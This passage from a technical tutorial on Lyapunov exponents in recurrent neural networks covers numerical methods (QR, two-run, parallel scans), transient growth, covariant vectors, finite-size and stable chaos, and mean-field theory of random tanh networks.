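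Following fewer vectors saves most of this work. In the QR factorisation, each column depends only on the columns before it, so the first 20 exponents are the same whether a program follows 20 vectors or all 1,024. Following 20 takes about 50 times fewer multiplications. That is enough to compute the largest exponent, and also the entropy rate if fewer than 20 exponents are positive. Computing the Kaplan–Yorke dimension requires enough vectors for the sum of their exponents to become negative. The mean exponent can be computed from the average of $\ln|\det J_t|$, without following any vectors.

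For large models, even one Jacobian is too big to store. A state of a million numbers has a Jacobian with $10^{12}$ entries, which take up 4 terabytes in single precision. But the algorithm only uses the product of the Jacobian with the columns of $Q$. Automatic differentiation can compute each Jacobian-vector product without forming the matrix, by carrying the derivative along with the value through each operation of the update. One product typically takes a small multiple of the compute of an ordinary step. Twenty vectors for this model occupy 80 megabytes, so computing its twenty largest exponents is feasible. Computing the complete spectrum is still impractical because it would need a million such vectors.

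### Estimating the largest exponent from two runs

The largest exponent can also be estimated without derivatives, by running two copies of the network. One copy starts at $h$ and the other at $h + \epsilon u$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $\epsilon$ is small, and both receive the same inputs and the same random draws, if there are any. After each step, the method records $\ln(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the distance between the copies, then moves the second copy along the line between them until they are $\epsilon$ apart again. The average of the logarithms recorded after a warm-up estimates $\lambda_1$.

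The repositioning is essential. Without it, two copies of a chaotic network that start $10^{-8}$ apart and separate exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per step will be about 1 apart after 370 steps, close to the maximum for a bounded state. In a stable network with an exponent of −0.1, the same initial distance shrinks to the level of double-precision rounding after about 180 steps. The choice of $\epsilon$ is likewise a compromise between distortion from the curvature of the update, which grows with $\epsilon$, and rounding error, which grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For states of size around 1, a reasonable value is $10^{-8}$ in double precision and a few times $10^{-4}$ in single precision, which gives a less accurate measurement.

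If Jacobian-vector products are available, the QR algorithm with a single vector gives the same exponent more accurately, since it has no $\epsilon$ to choose. The two-run method is still the natural choice when the software provides no derivatives, and it is a good test of a Jacobian derived by hand. After one step, the difference between the two copies divided by $\epsilon$ should match $J_t u$. If the perturbation includes the cell vector of an LSTM, this comparison shows whether the Jacobian is missing a block.

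### Computing the steps in parallel

The QR algorithm must run in order because each factorisation starts from the vectors that the previous one produced. Matrix multiplication alone can run in parallel. A computer can multiply 1,024 Jacobians in neighbouring pairs, then keep multiplying the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds instead of 1,023. A parallel prefix scan works this way and also yields all the intermediate products. Heinsen and Kozachkov explain that a scan is difficult to use here because scaling the vectors to length 1 depends on their current size, which is not available in advance. Without scaling, the numbers become too large or too small for the floating-point format.

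They solve this by storing each number as its logarithm, in a form they call generalized orders of magnitude. The real part is the logarithm of the absolute value, and the imaginary part is 0 for positive numbers and $\pi$ for negative ones. Thus −20 becomes $2.996 + \pi i$. Multiplication becomes addition, and a pair of single-precision numbers can represent magnitudes up to about $e^{10^{38}}$. All the chains of random matrices that had failed in ordinary formats ran to their full length of a million steps. Multiplying matrices in this form took about twice as long as ordinary matrix multiplication.

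The larger numerical range is enough for estimating the largest exponent. One scan gives the final length of a single vector, and the estimate is the logarithm of that length divided by the elapsed time. The full spectrum is harder because the columns can still collapse onto one direction. Heinsen and Kozachkov therefore check the angles between columns during the scan. When two columns are nearly parallel, the program replaces the set with perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace, then continues. After the scan, it performs the QR factorisations for all steps in parallel and averages the logarithms as usual. With enough processors, the running time grows logarithmically with the number of steps.

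They tested both methods on dynamical systems from fields including astrophysics, climatology and biochemistry, and report accurate estimates orders of magnitude faster than the sequential algorithm on a single graphics processor. For the full spectrum, the speed advantage began to level off at around 100,000 steps, when the QR factorisations occupied the whole processor. Most of these systems have only a few dimensions, so the results may not carry over to trained networks. A scan multiplies matrices by matrices, whereas the sequential method for $\lambda_1$ multiplies a matrix by a vector, so the scan needs more arithmetic by a factor roughly proportional to the state dimension. Memory is a tighter limit, because the full Jacobian of a 512-unit LSTM has about a million entries, and storing 100,000 such Jacobians in this format would take about 840 gigabytes. For a network of that size,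 running many texts in parallel keeps the processor busy with far less memory.

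## Growth over finite times and for large perturbations

A Lyapunov exponent describes how an infinitely small perturbation grows or shrinks over infinitely many steps. Real perturbations have a finite size, and we usually care about their effect over the next ten or a few hundred steps of a particular text. Over that span, a perturbation can grow to many times its original size even if every exponent is negative, and a large enough one can permanently change the network's behavior.

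### Transient growth

A system with two state dimensions and the same Jacobian at every step is enough to produce the effect:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.9 and both Lyapunov exponents are $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$, which implies a half-life of 6.6 steps. A perturbation along the first axis does halve at that rate. For one along the second axis, (0, 1), each step shrinks both components by a tenth but also adds ten times the second component to the first. After $n$ steps it has become

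$$J^n \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10\,n\,0.9^{\,n-1} \\ 0.9^{\,n} \end{pmatrix}.$$

At first the factor $n$ grows faster than the power of 0.9 shrinks. The perturbation is 10 times its initial length after one step and peaks at 38.7 times at steps 9 and 10. It first falls below its initial length at step 63.

The QR algorithm misses all of this if it starts from the identity matrix. $J$ is already upper triangular, so every factorisation gives $Q_t = I$ and $R_t = J$, and both running averages equal −0.105 from the first step. The averages use only the diagonal of $R_t$, and the entry of 10 lies above it. Engelken and colleagues describe the diagonal entries as stretching and shrinking, and the off-diagonal entries as shearing. The singular values of the finite product depend on both.

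| Steps | Length of the perturbation that began as (0, 1) | Larger finite-time exponent | Smaller finite-time exponent | Both QR averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.311 | −2.521 | −0.105 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.366 | −0.576 | −0.105 |
| 20 | 27.0 | 0.165 | −0.376 | −0.105 |
| 63 | 0.92 | −0.001 | −0.209 | −0.105 |
| 100 | 0.030 | −0.035 | −0.175 | −0.105 |
| 1,000 | $2 \times 10^{-42}$ | −0.096 | −0.115 | −0.105 |

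Starting QR from (0, 1) instead would show the growth in the first running average. But the first column soon turns towards the first axis, so a warm-up period would discard the steps that show this growth. It is safer to save the matrices $R_t$ and multiply them over a short window. When the program follows all $N$ vectors, this product has the same singular values as the Jacobian product over that window, because the $Q$ matrices only rotate or reflect. The window must be short enough to avoid the loss of precision that affects direct multiplication.

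Matrices that can amplify in this way despite small eigenvalues are non-normal, meaning that their eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Changing the lower right entry of $J$ to 0.8 makes the mechanism easier to see. The eigenvectors are now (1, 0) and (1, −0.01), only 0.6° apart, and the perturbation (0, 1) equals 100 times the first minus 100 times the second. It is short only because these two long components nearly cancel. The second component shrinks faster than the first, so the two no longer cancel as closely, and the perturbation grows to 26.9 times its initial length by step 6. Perpendicular components cannot cancel, so a constant normal matrix with eigenvalues below 1 in size shrinks every perturbation from the first step.

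The overshoot, like any finite-time exponent, depends on the units. If we measure the first component of the original example in units 100 times as large, the entry of 10 becomes 0.1, the largest singular value of the Jacobian is 0.951, and no perturbation grows. In the old units, therefore, no perturbation can exceed 100 times its initial length. Contraction analysis generalises this argument to give guaranteed bounds on overshoot. The growth in the old units still matters if an output depends on the first component, or if the growth drives a tanh unit towards its limits.

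### Non-normal networks and memory

Transient growth can help a network remember. In a delay line, a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next, an input moves one place per step and later inputs do not overwrite it. *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)* (Kerg, Goyette and colleagues, 2019) simulates linear chains of 100 units, including one that multiplies the signal by 1.05 at every link. An input to the first unit of that chain grows 125-fold in 99 steps, then disappears at the next step. The chain retains its input for those 99 steps even though all its eigenvalues are zero and every Lyapunov exponent is therefore minus infinity.

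Amplification matters because real units are noisy. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (2008), Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky measured memory by Fisher information, which here means how strongly the distribution of present states depends on an input $k$ steps ago. For a linear chain with link weight $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and independent noise of variance 1 in every unit at every step, it is

$$M(k) = \frac{\alpha^k}{1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^k}, \qquad k < N.$$

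The numerator is the squared size of the signal, and the denominator is the noise accumulated in the unit that now holds it. For an input from 99 steps ago, this ratio is 0.000004 if the link weight is 0.95, 0.01 if it is 1 and 0.093 if it is 1.05. With weights above 1, early noise grows along with the signal, but the noise each later unit adds is smaller relative to the signal. Kerg and colleagues report that Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky proved that a delay line reaches the highest possible values of this measure for delays up to the number of units.

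A pure delay line can do little except store. Kerg and colleagues therefore study a wider class, using the Schur decomposition

$$V = P(\Lambda + T)P^{\top}.$$

$P$ is orthogonal, $\Lambda$ is (block) diagonal and contains the eigenvalues, and $T$ is strictly lower triangular. The columns of $P$ are perpendicular patterns of activity, and $T$ holds one-way connections from each pattern to later ones. Changing $T$ doesn't change the eigenvalues but can create transient growth. Kerg and colleagues prove that a strictly triangular network close to a delay line has nearly as good a memory as the delay line. In their calculations, adding small diagonal entries also extended memory beyond $N$ steps, with little loss of earlier memory. If all the eigenvalues have magnitude 1, growth from $T$ is polynomial in the number of steps instead of exponential.

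They then trained networks that could adjust both parts, with a penalty that kept the eigenvalues near size 1. When the task was to copy ten symbols after a delay of 200 steps, training left $T$ practically zero, and the recurrent matrix stayed orthogonal. When the task was to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, $T$ developed considerable structure, including a delay-line pattern, and the average eigenvalue size fell to 0.958. In a linear network, an eigenvalue of that size would by itself give a half-life of 16 steps.

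The benefit for prediction was modest. With 1,024 units and training sequences of 300 characters, the non-normal network reached 1.49 bits per character (lower is better), against 1.55 for the best orthogonal network. $T$ adds about half a million parameters at this size, so a fairer comparison is at equal parameter counts, where the figures were 1.49 and 1.52. An LSTM reached 1.37. Training evidently uses non-normality when a task requires continuous computation. The weights alone don't determine the size of the transient growth on actual text, however, because the step Jacobians also contain the slopes of the activation function.

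### Which directions grow

Over a chosen window of steps, the singular vectors of the Jacobian product give the directions of the perturbations that grow most. The right singular vectors are perpendicular directions at the start of the window, and the product maps them into the directions of the left singular vectors. In the worked example over ten steps, the perturbation that grows most starts almost exactly along the second axis and ends almost exactly along the first. The singular vectors generally change with the window and with the choice of units.

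Random perturbations are a poor way to look for these directions in a large network. The root-mean-square growth of a random perturbation is $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_N^2)/N}$. If one direction in a thousand grows 38.7-fold and all the others vanish, this growth is only 1.2, so someone who tested only random noise would conclude that the network amplifies perturbations very little.

Covariant Lyapunov vectors are a set of directions defined at every step. The Jacobian maps the $i$-th vector at one step onto a multiple of the $i$-th vector at the next, and the long-run average of the logarithm of that multiple is $\lambda_i$. For a constant Jacobian with distinct exponents, these vectors are the eigenvectors. Mathematicians had long known of them, but *Characterizing dynamics with covariant Lyapunov vectors* (Ginelli, Poggi and colleagues, 2007) introduced a practical method of computing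 them.

Only the first column of $Q$ from the QR algorithm has this property, because the algorithm keeps making the other columns perpendicular to it and to each other. In the example with 0.9 and 0.8 on the diagonal, the columns settle on the two axes, 90° apart, while the covariant vectors are 0.6° apart. Such a small angle is a warning sign of transient growth. The original example, with two equal exponents, has only one eigenvector. Ginelli and colleagues expect their vectors to be ill-defined in such cases and recommend treating directions that share an exponent as a group.

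Their algorithm uses the off-diagonal entries of $R_t$ that the calculation of exponents leaves out:

1. Run the QR algorithm forward, past the end of the stretch of interest, and save $Q_t$ and $R_t$ at each step.
2. At the final step, choose an arbitrary invertible upper triangular matrix $C$.
3. Go backwards with $C_{t-1} = R_t^{-1} C_t$, scaling each column to length 1 at every step.
4. Once the columns have settled, the columns of $Q_t C_t$ are the covariant vectors.

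The backward pass works because going backwards reverses the order of growth rates. Among the directions in the span of the first $i$ columns of $Q$, the one that grows most slowly forwards grows fastest backwards, so almost any vector in that subspace turns towards it. Because the pass runs backwards, the vectors at a given step depend on later inputs and can only be computed after a run has ended.

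Storage is the main burden. For a 512-unit LSTM, the full matrices for 1,000 steps take up about 13 gigabytes in double precision. Following only the first 20 vectors reduces this to less than 0.2 gigabytes. Ginelli and colleagues suggest saving the run only occasionally and recomputing the steps in between.

Covariant vectors also better indicate which units take part in a slow or unstable direction. In chains of coupled units, Ginelli and colleagues found that each covariant vector was concentrated on a limited group of sites, whereas the QR vectors spread out. They attribute this spreading entirely to the repeated straightening. In networks with all-to-all random connections, however, Engelken and colleagues found that the first covariant vector had a participation ratio (an effective number of units involved) of about a third of the network.

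### Variation between inputs and stretches of a run

The worked example has the same Jacobian at every step, so its finite-time exponents depend only on the length of the window. In a network that reads text they also depend on where the window begins:

$$\lambda_i^{(\tau)}(s) = \frac{1}{\tau} \ln \sigma_i\big(J_{s+\tau} \cdots J_{s+1}\big).$$

*Full Lyapunov Spectra of Random Neural Networks, Part I* (Wang and Dai, 2026) calculates these spectra analytically. It uses singular values in the same way and distinguishes them from QR averages over a few steps.

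The unit in the first section multiplied perturbations alternately by 1.2 and 0.8. If a coin toss picks the factor at each step instead, the long-run exponent is still −0.020, but the exponent over a finite time varies with the tosses.

| Window | Standard deviation of the exponent | Windows with net growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.203 | 50% |
| 10 steps | 0.064 | 38% |
| 100 steps | 0.020 | 14% |
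| 1,000 steps | 0.006 | 0.07% |

The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the window length, so a window 100 times as long has a tenth of the spread. Large deviations become rare much faster. The general form, as Politi and Torcini (2009), in *Stable chaos*, give it, is

$$P(\lambda, t) \approx e^{-G(\lambda)\,t},$$

where $G$ is zero at the most probable exponent and positive elsewhere. In the coin-toss example $G(0)$ is about 0.005, so in long windows the chance of net growth halves roughly every 137 steps.

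Correlated inputs slow this narrowing. If the factor of 1.2 or 0.8 persisted for 50 steps at a time, a window of 100 steps would contain only about two independent draws, and the standard deviation would be roughly 0.14 instead of 0.02. So for a document that alternates between prose, tables and code, the distribution of finite-time exponents for each kind of passage is more informative than one average.

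After 1,000 steps a typical perturbation has shrunk to about $10^{-9}$ of its initial size, but the expected size still equals the initial size exactly, because the average of 1.2 and 0.8 is 1. Extremely rare runs with enormous growth make up nearly all of that expected value, and a simulation of a few thousand runs would probably contain none of them.

### Perturbations too large for the linear prediction

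Everything so far has assumed that the Jacobian along the original run also describes the perturbed run. This stops being true once the perturbation changes the slopes of the units. The smallest example is a tanh unit without input,

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1}),$$

which settles at either 0.9575 or −0.9575, depending on the sign of its starting value. At both points the step Jacobian is 0.166 and the Lyapunov exponent is −1.79, so an infinitesimal perturbation loses five sixths of its size at every step. Pushing the unit down from 0.9575 by various amounts gives the following differences from the undisturbed run.

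| Size of push | Linear prediction after 3 steps | Actual difference after 3 steps | Actual ÷ predicted | Eventual difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000046 | 0.000047 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00046 | 0.00059 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0023 | 0.0117 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0041 | 0.535 | 129 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.0046 | 1.28 | 278 | 1.915 |

At 0.9575 the unit is nearly saturated. A large push moves it into a region where tanh is much steeper, and the unit recovers far more slowly than predicted. The last push moves the unit across zero, the boundary between the two basins of attraction (sets of starting states that lead to the same long-run behavior), and it never returns. The exponent at the new resting point is again −1.79, so comparing the spectrum before and after the push would not reveal the change.

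The linear prediction can also be too large. If the same unit starts at exactly 0, a tiny perturbation doubles at every step. For a perturbation of $10^{-6}$, linear extrapolation gives about 1,070 after 30 steps, but saturation stops the growth at 0.9575. Transient growth makes saturation happen sooner. An amplification of 38.7 would turn an initial change of 0.1 into one of nearly 4, about twice the full range of a tanh unit, so the linear prediction holds only for perturbations much smaller than 0.1.

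Engelken and colleagues warn that even when infinitesimally different states converge, a network is not guaranteed to be stable against finite perturbations. They mention, without showing the data, that trained rate networks, whose units represent firing rates as continuous numbers, often have several stable states.

A finite-size Lyapunov exponent measures growth at a stated distance between two runs. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, developed it for turbulence, where small eddies change quickly and large ones slowly. A later paper, Boffetta, Giuliani and colleagues, in *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, writes it as

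$$\lambda(\delta) = \frac{\ln r}{\langle T_r(\delta) \rangle},$$

where $T_r(\delta)$ is the time the distance takes to grow from $\delta$ to $r\delta$, and the average is over many pairs of runs. To measure it, one sets a ladder of thresholds, each $r$ times the one before, and starts each pair well below the lowest threshold, so that the difference has time to turn towards the fastest-growing direction. A clock then records how long the distance takes to climb each rung. The factor $r$ should be small, for instance 2, because a large one would mix growth at different scales. As $\delta$ goes to zero, the result approaches the ordinary largest exponent.

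Boffetta and colleagues applied this to two coupled Lorenz systems (three-variable models of convection, a standard example of chaos), one running about ten times as fast as the other. The largest exponent of the coupled system was 11.5 per unit of time, close to that of the fast part alone. Small errors in the slow part grew at that rate. Once they exceeded the strength of the coupling, 0.01, their growth rate dropped close to 0.9, the exponent of the slow part alone, because errors in the fast part had already reached their maximum. If the rate switched sharply at 0.01, an error of $10^{-6}$ in the slow part would take about 5.9 time units to reach 1, compared with 1.2 if it grew at the largest exponent throughout.

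A trained network might show the same separation if some of its units respond to individual characters and others follow the topic of a paragraph. Its largest exponent could then describe errors that soon stop growing and barely affect the slower units.

For perturbations that decay, each threshold is smaller than the last, and the method measures how long the distance takes to fall from one to the next. Politi and Torcini use this version in a random model of the difference between two runs, with parameters at the boundary between decay and spreading. The exponent is almost zero for large differences and falls to the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, which is negative, only when the difference is below a certain size.

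### Stable chaos

In some systems, infinitesimal perturbations die out while finite ones spread, and the activity looks highly irregular. Physicists call this stable chaos. The largest Lyapunov exponent of such a system is negative, so the system counts as stable by that criterion.

Politi and Torcini review the standard example, a chain of sites that each hold a number between 0 and 1. Each site applies a simple map, then mixes its value with those of its neighbours. The map is steep (slope 2.7) up to a certain point, where it drops abruptly, and nearly flat (slope 0.1) beyond it. Two copies of the chain converge as long as corresponding sites stay on the same side of the drop. If a site falls just left of the drop in one copy and just right of it in the other, even a tiny difference immediately becomes large, and the coupling passes it to the neighbours.

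A finite chain eventually reaches a periodic orbit, so the irregular activity is a transient. Its average length can grow exponentially with the number of sites, and Politi and Torcini report that with 100 sites the periodic state is already practically unreachable. Zou, Guan and Lai (2009), in *Dynamical formation of stable irregular transients in discontinuous map systems*, found that during such transients the state repeatedly approaches a basin boundary and then jumps to a remote region.

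A single site cannot sustain this behavior. According to *Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems*, coupling between sites sustains locally amplified differences by spreading them. Its approximate theory compares the average logarithm of the expansion factor, which would be −0.020 in the coin-toss example above, with the logarithm of the average factor, which would be 0. Coupling shifts the finite-size exponent from the average logarithm towards the logarithm of the average, so rare episodes of strong growth have more effect than they would in an isolated site.

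Networks of spiking neurons are the closest neural case, because a spike is an all-or-nothing event. *Self-sustained irregular activity in an ensemble of neural oscillators* (2015) traces the first neural observation to a sparsely connected network of integrate-and-fire neurons, simple models that spike when their voltage reaches a threshold. Clark notes that in some balanced networks, where excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, removing a single spike can change the later activity even though infinitesimal perturbations decay.

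It is less clear whether stable chaos matters for ordinary trained networks, whose activation functions are continuous. Politi and Torcini replaced the abrupt drop with a steep but continuous slope. The largest exponent stayed negative only while the drop was narrower than about 0.0003, or a slope of around 3,000. Finite perturbations continued to spread faster than infinitesimal ones up to a width of about 0.0012. A single tanh unit would need a very large weight to be that steep. Something similar is more plausible in free-running generation, because the next token is a discrete choice. A small change in the state usually leaves the token the same, but occasionally it changes the token and hence all later inputs.

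### A test of linearity

Comparing a Jacobian product with perturbed runs of the network directly tests how far the product can be trusted. Unlike the two-run method for estimating the largest exponent, this test never moves the runs back together.

1. Run the network on a fixed text and save the state at several starting points, after the initial transient.
2. Choose the directions to test: the leading right singular vector for the number of steps of interest, a few random directions, and any specific perturbation whose effect matters. Scale each to length 1 and call it $u_0$.
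3. Choose sizes $\epsilon$ from about $10^{-4}$ to 1 times the typical fluctuation of the state, in steps of 3 or 10. For a steering signal, include the size at which it will actually be used.
4. For each size, start copies at $h_0 + \epsilon u_0$ and $h_0 - \epsilon u_0$, feed them the same inputs as the original run, and record the actual difference $d_t$ from that run at every step.
5. Compute the linear prediction $\pm\epsilon u_t$ from $u_t = J_t u_{t-1}$, using Jacobian-vector products.
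6. Calculate the relative error $\|d_t \mp \epsilon u_t\| / \|\epsilon u_t\|$ and note the first step at which it exceeds a chosen tolerance, such as 10%.

The relative error is a better check than comparing lengths, because two vectors can have the same length and point in different directions. In a smooth network, this error should fall in proportion to $\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small. For example, the error for the tanh unit above after three steps is 27% for a push of 0.1 and 2.3% for a push of 0.01. As in the two-run method, an error that does not shrink with $\epsilon$ suggests a mistake in the Jacobian, and an error that rises again at the smallest values of $\epsilon$ suggests rounding.

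Results for individual starting points are more useful than their average. Near a basin boundary, a perturbation of a given size may die out for nine starting points and permanently change the state for the tenth, and the average difference would describe neither outcome. How the proportion of permanent changes depends on the perturbation size $\epsilon$ also helps identify their cause. If the runs stay a minimum distance from any basin boundary, permanent changes disappear below some size. If the cause is abrupt jumps of the kind that produce stable chaos, the frequency of permanent changes is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, because halving the distance between two copies halves the chance that they fall on opposite sides of a jump.

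## Stable and chaotic regimes in random networks

Training usually starts from random recurrent weights, so a network's initial Lyapunov spectrum is that of a random network. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe independent Gaussian weights as a popular starting point in machine learning. Random networks are also, so far, the only large nonlinear networks whose whole spectrum theorists have calculated. These calculations show how weight size, saturation, inputs and gates each change the exponents.

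### The 1988 model and its transition

Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers introduced the standard model in 1988. Each of its $N$ units relaxes towards zero while receiving a weighted sum of the other units' outputs:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = -a_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} V_{ij}\tanh(a_j).$$

The weights $V_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $g^2/N$, and $g$ is the coupling strength. The division by $N$ keeps the total input to a unit the same size in networks of any size. Time runs in units of each unit's own time constant, so the exponents are rates per time constant. A computer can advance the model in steps of length $\delta$:

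$$a(t+\delta) = (1-\delta)\,a(t) + \delta\, V\tanh(a(t)).$$

When $\delta = 1$, the first term, the leak, disappears, leaving the tanh network of the first section without input or bias. The widely used library PyTorch draws the weights of such a network uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{N}$ by default. Their variance is $1/(3N)$, so the network starts at $g = 0.58$.

Dynamical mean-field theory replaces the network by a single typical unit. The input to a unit is a sum of many small terms with independent random weights, so in a large network it behaves like Gaussian noise. The covariance of this noise between two times is $g^2$ times the average of $\tanh a(t)\tanh a(t')$ over all units. But those units are typical too, so the noise that drives a unit must have the same statistics as the noise that such units produce. For $\delta = 1$ this condition fixes the variance $q$ of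 the activity:

$$q = g^2\,\big\langle \tanh^2(\sqrt{q}\,z)\big\rangle,$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable. Because $\tanh^2 x$ is less than $x^2$ for every non-zero $x$, the right-hand side is less than $g^2 q$ whenever $q$ is positive. If $g \le 1$, the only solution is $q = 0$ and all activity dies out. Above 1 a second solution appears, for example $q = 2.12$ at $g = 2$.

The original letter only summarises the derivation. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) gives it step by step and reports Crisanti's confirmation that the original calculations were largely the same. *Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) rederives the equations by a more systematic method, which also yields general conditions for their solutions to be stable.

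Persistent activity need not be chaotic, so the perturbations need a calculation of their own. At $\delta = 1$, a perturbation $u$ becomes $\sum_j V_{ij} s_j u_j$ at unit $i$ after one step, where $s_j$ is the slope of tanh at $a_j$. The random weights make these terms add like independent noise, so the squared length of the perturbation changes by a factor of $g^2\langle s^2\rangle$, and

$$\lambda_1 = \ln\!\big(g\sqrt{\langle s^2\rangle}\big).$$

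Clark credits this formula to Lutz Molgedey, Johannes Schuchhardt and Heinz Georg Schuster, who published it in 1992. Below the transition every slope is 1, so $\lambda_1 = \ln g$. PyTorch's default initialization gives $\lambda_1 = -0.55$, so a perturbation halves every 1.3 steps. At $g = 2$ the root-mean-square slope is 0.584 and a perturbation grows by a factor of 1.167 per step, so $\lambda_1 = 0.155$. If the units did not saturate, $\lambda_1$ would be 0.693.

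In continuous time the slopes persist from one moment to the next, and their correlations enter the result. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers found that the growth rate follows from an equation of the same form as the Schrödinger equation in quantum mechanics, with potential $1 - g^2 C(\tau)$. Here $C(\tau)$ is the average product of a unit's slopes at two times $\tau$ apart. If $E_0$ is the lowest energy,

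$$\lambda_1 = -1 + \sqrt{1 - E_0}.$$

When all slopes equal 1, this reduces to $g - 1$, so the sign again changes at $g = 1$. For $g > 1$, Wang and Dai calculate the values below.

| Coupling strength $g$ | $\lambda_1$ per time constant | Doubling time, in time constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.0119 | 58 |
| 1.5 | 0.0467 | 15 |
| 2.5 | 0.176 | 3.9 |

Chaos is therefore very weak just above the transition. Engelken and colleagues give the leading term of the largest Lyapunov exponent there as $(g-1)^2/2$, but this is accurate only very close to the transition. At $g = 1.2$ it gives 0.02, which is already about two thirds too high.

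### The spectrum on each side

Below the transition the network settles at zero and its Jacobian is constant, so the exponents follow from the eigenvalues of $V$. According to the circular law of random-matrix theory, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius $g$ in the complex plane. In continuous time an eigenvalue $\mu$ gives the exponent $-1 + \mathrm{Re}\,\mu$, so the density of exponents is a semicircle from $-1-g$ to $-1+g$. At $\delta = 1$ the exponent is $\ln|\mu|$, and the fraction of exponents below $s$ is $e^{2s}/g^2$.

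The discrete-time network ($\delta = 1$) has many more slow directions than the continuous-time one. At $g = 0.99$, just below the transition, 16% of its exponents lie above −0.1, compared with only 1.6% in continuous time. This is because any eigenvalue near the edge of the disc gives slow decay in discrete time, while in continuous time the eigenvalue's real part must be close to 1. These exponents also don't measure transient growth, which can be large because the largest singular value of such a Gaussian matrix is close to $2g$. At $g = 0.99$, one step of the discrete network can therefore nearly double a perturbation.

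Above the transition, Engelken and colleagues computed spectra numerically. When they plotted the exponents against rank divided by $N$, the curves for different network sizes coincided. The entropy rate and the attractor dimension therefore grew in proportion to $N$, which they confirmed over two orders of magnitude. Physicists call this extensive chaos and expect it in systems made of many weakly interacting parts, such as a large volume of fluid, but a network in which every unit connects to every other has no such parts.

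In continuous-time networks, the attractor dimension peaked at less than 10% of $N$, so a strongly chaotic network of 1,000 units moves on an attractor of fewer than 100 dimensions. Stronger coupling raises the largest exponent but also saturates more units. Saturated units transmit almost none of a small perturbation, so the number of positive exponents eventually falls.

The exponents average −1 per time constant at every coupling strength, because the leak alone sets how fast volume contracts. In a large network they are also symmetric about −1, so a largest exponent of 0.176 implies a smallest near −2.176. Engelken and colleagues trace this symmetry to time reversal. In coordinates that shrink along with the leak, reversing time only flips the sign of every weight, and a Gaussian weight is equally likely to have either sign.

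Coarser time steps destroy the symmetry. They make the lowest exponents much more negative but also increase the number of positive ones, so the dimension and entropy rate grow strongly. The 10% limit should therefore not be applied to an ordinary trained network that updates in discrete steps.

Engelken and colleagues also took the Jacobians from a run, shuffled their order and recomputed the Lyapunov spectrum. The spectrum hardly changed just above the transition, where successive Jacobians are almost identical, or at very strong coupling, where they quickly become unrelated. It was also unchanged at $\delta = 1$. In these cases they could approximate the spectrum with random-matrix theory. At intermediate coupling the order matters, and the full spectrum remained an open problem, which the 1988 paper had already identified.

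### Two derivations of the full spectrum

In October 2026 two preprints offered solutions. Clark's starts with a way to count decaying directions. If every step multiplies a perturbation in one direction by $m$, and a single step also adds a push of 1, many histories fit this push because the starting value is free. Only one of them stays bounded in both the distant past and the distant future.

If $m = 0.5$, this history is zero until the push, 1 just after it, then 0.5, 0.25 and so on. If $m = 2$, it grows in magnitude from near zero in the distant past to −1 just as the push arrives, and the push returns it to zero. The value just after the push is 1 for a decaying direction and 0 for a growing one, so the sum of these values over all directions is the number of decaying directions.

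To count the exponents below another threshold $s$, Clark multiplies each Jacobian by $e^{-\delta s}$, which lowers every exponent by $s$, and then counts the negative ones. With the exponents 0.05, 0.01, −0.02, −0.10 and −0.50 from the first section, the count is 3 at $s = 0$ and 2 at $s = -0.05$. For a whole network, the count equals the trace of a matrix of responses to pushes. This first step is exact at any network size if the Jacobians are invertible and no exponent equals $s$.

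The second part makes the bounded history easier to calculate. Clark minimises the squared error in the perturbation equation plus $\eta^2$ times the squared size of the whole history. This problem always has a unique solution, which approaches the bounded history as $\eta$ goes to zero. The equations for this solution couple a quantity that runs forward in time to one that runs backward.

The third part uses the cavity method. Clark adds one unit to a large network, with random weights that are independent of the network's activity before the addition. Each weight is tiny, so the new unit disturbs the others only slightly. The effect of their response on the new unit can be described by two functions of the time lag. Since the new unit is typical, averaging over its behavior must give the same two functions. This leaves a single-unit problem with a randomly varying slope, which Clark solves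 numerically.

The exact count requires $\eta$ to go to zero before $N$ goes to infinity, but the cavity method requires the opposite order. Clark assumes without proof that the order makes no difference. His theory recovers the stable spectra and the formulas for $\lambda_1$ above. He also compared it with simulations of 4,096 units at $g = 3$ and $g = 5$, using four step sizes from 0.05 to 0.5, and the plotted spectra agree closely.

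Wang and Dai calculate spectra for finite times as well as in the long-run limit. Their finite-time theory gives a smoothed count of the exponents above a threshold $\mu$ after time $T$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{2T(\mu - \lambda_i)}}.$$

Exponents far above the threshold each contribute 1 to the sum, and those far below it contribute 0. At $T = 4$, an exponent 0.1 above the threshold contributes 0.69, so the curve blurs details finer than roughly $1/T$.

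Wang and Dai's main assumption is that a network's slope histories can be replaced with independent random ones that have the statistics of mean-field theory. In a real network, however, the weights that amplify perturbations also produce the activity that sets the slopes. In their numerical tests at $T = 4$ with 1,024 units, the predicted fraction of exponents above any tested threshold differed from direct simulation by less than 0.006 at each of three coupling strengths.

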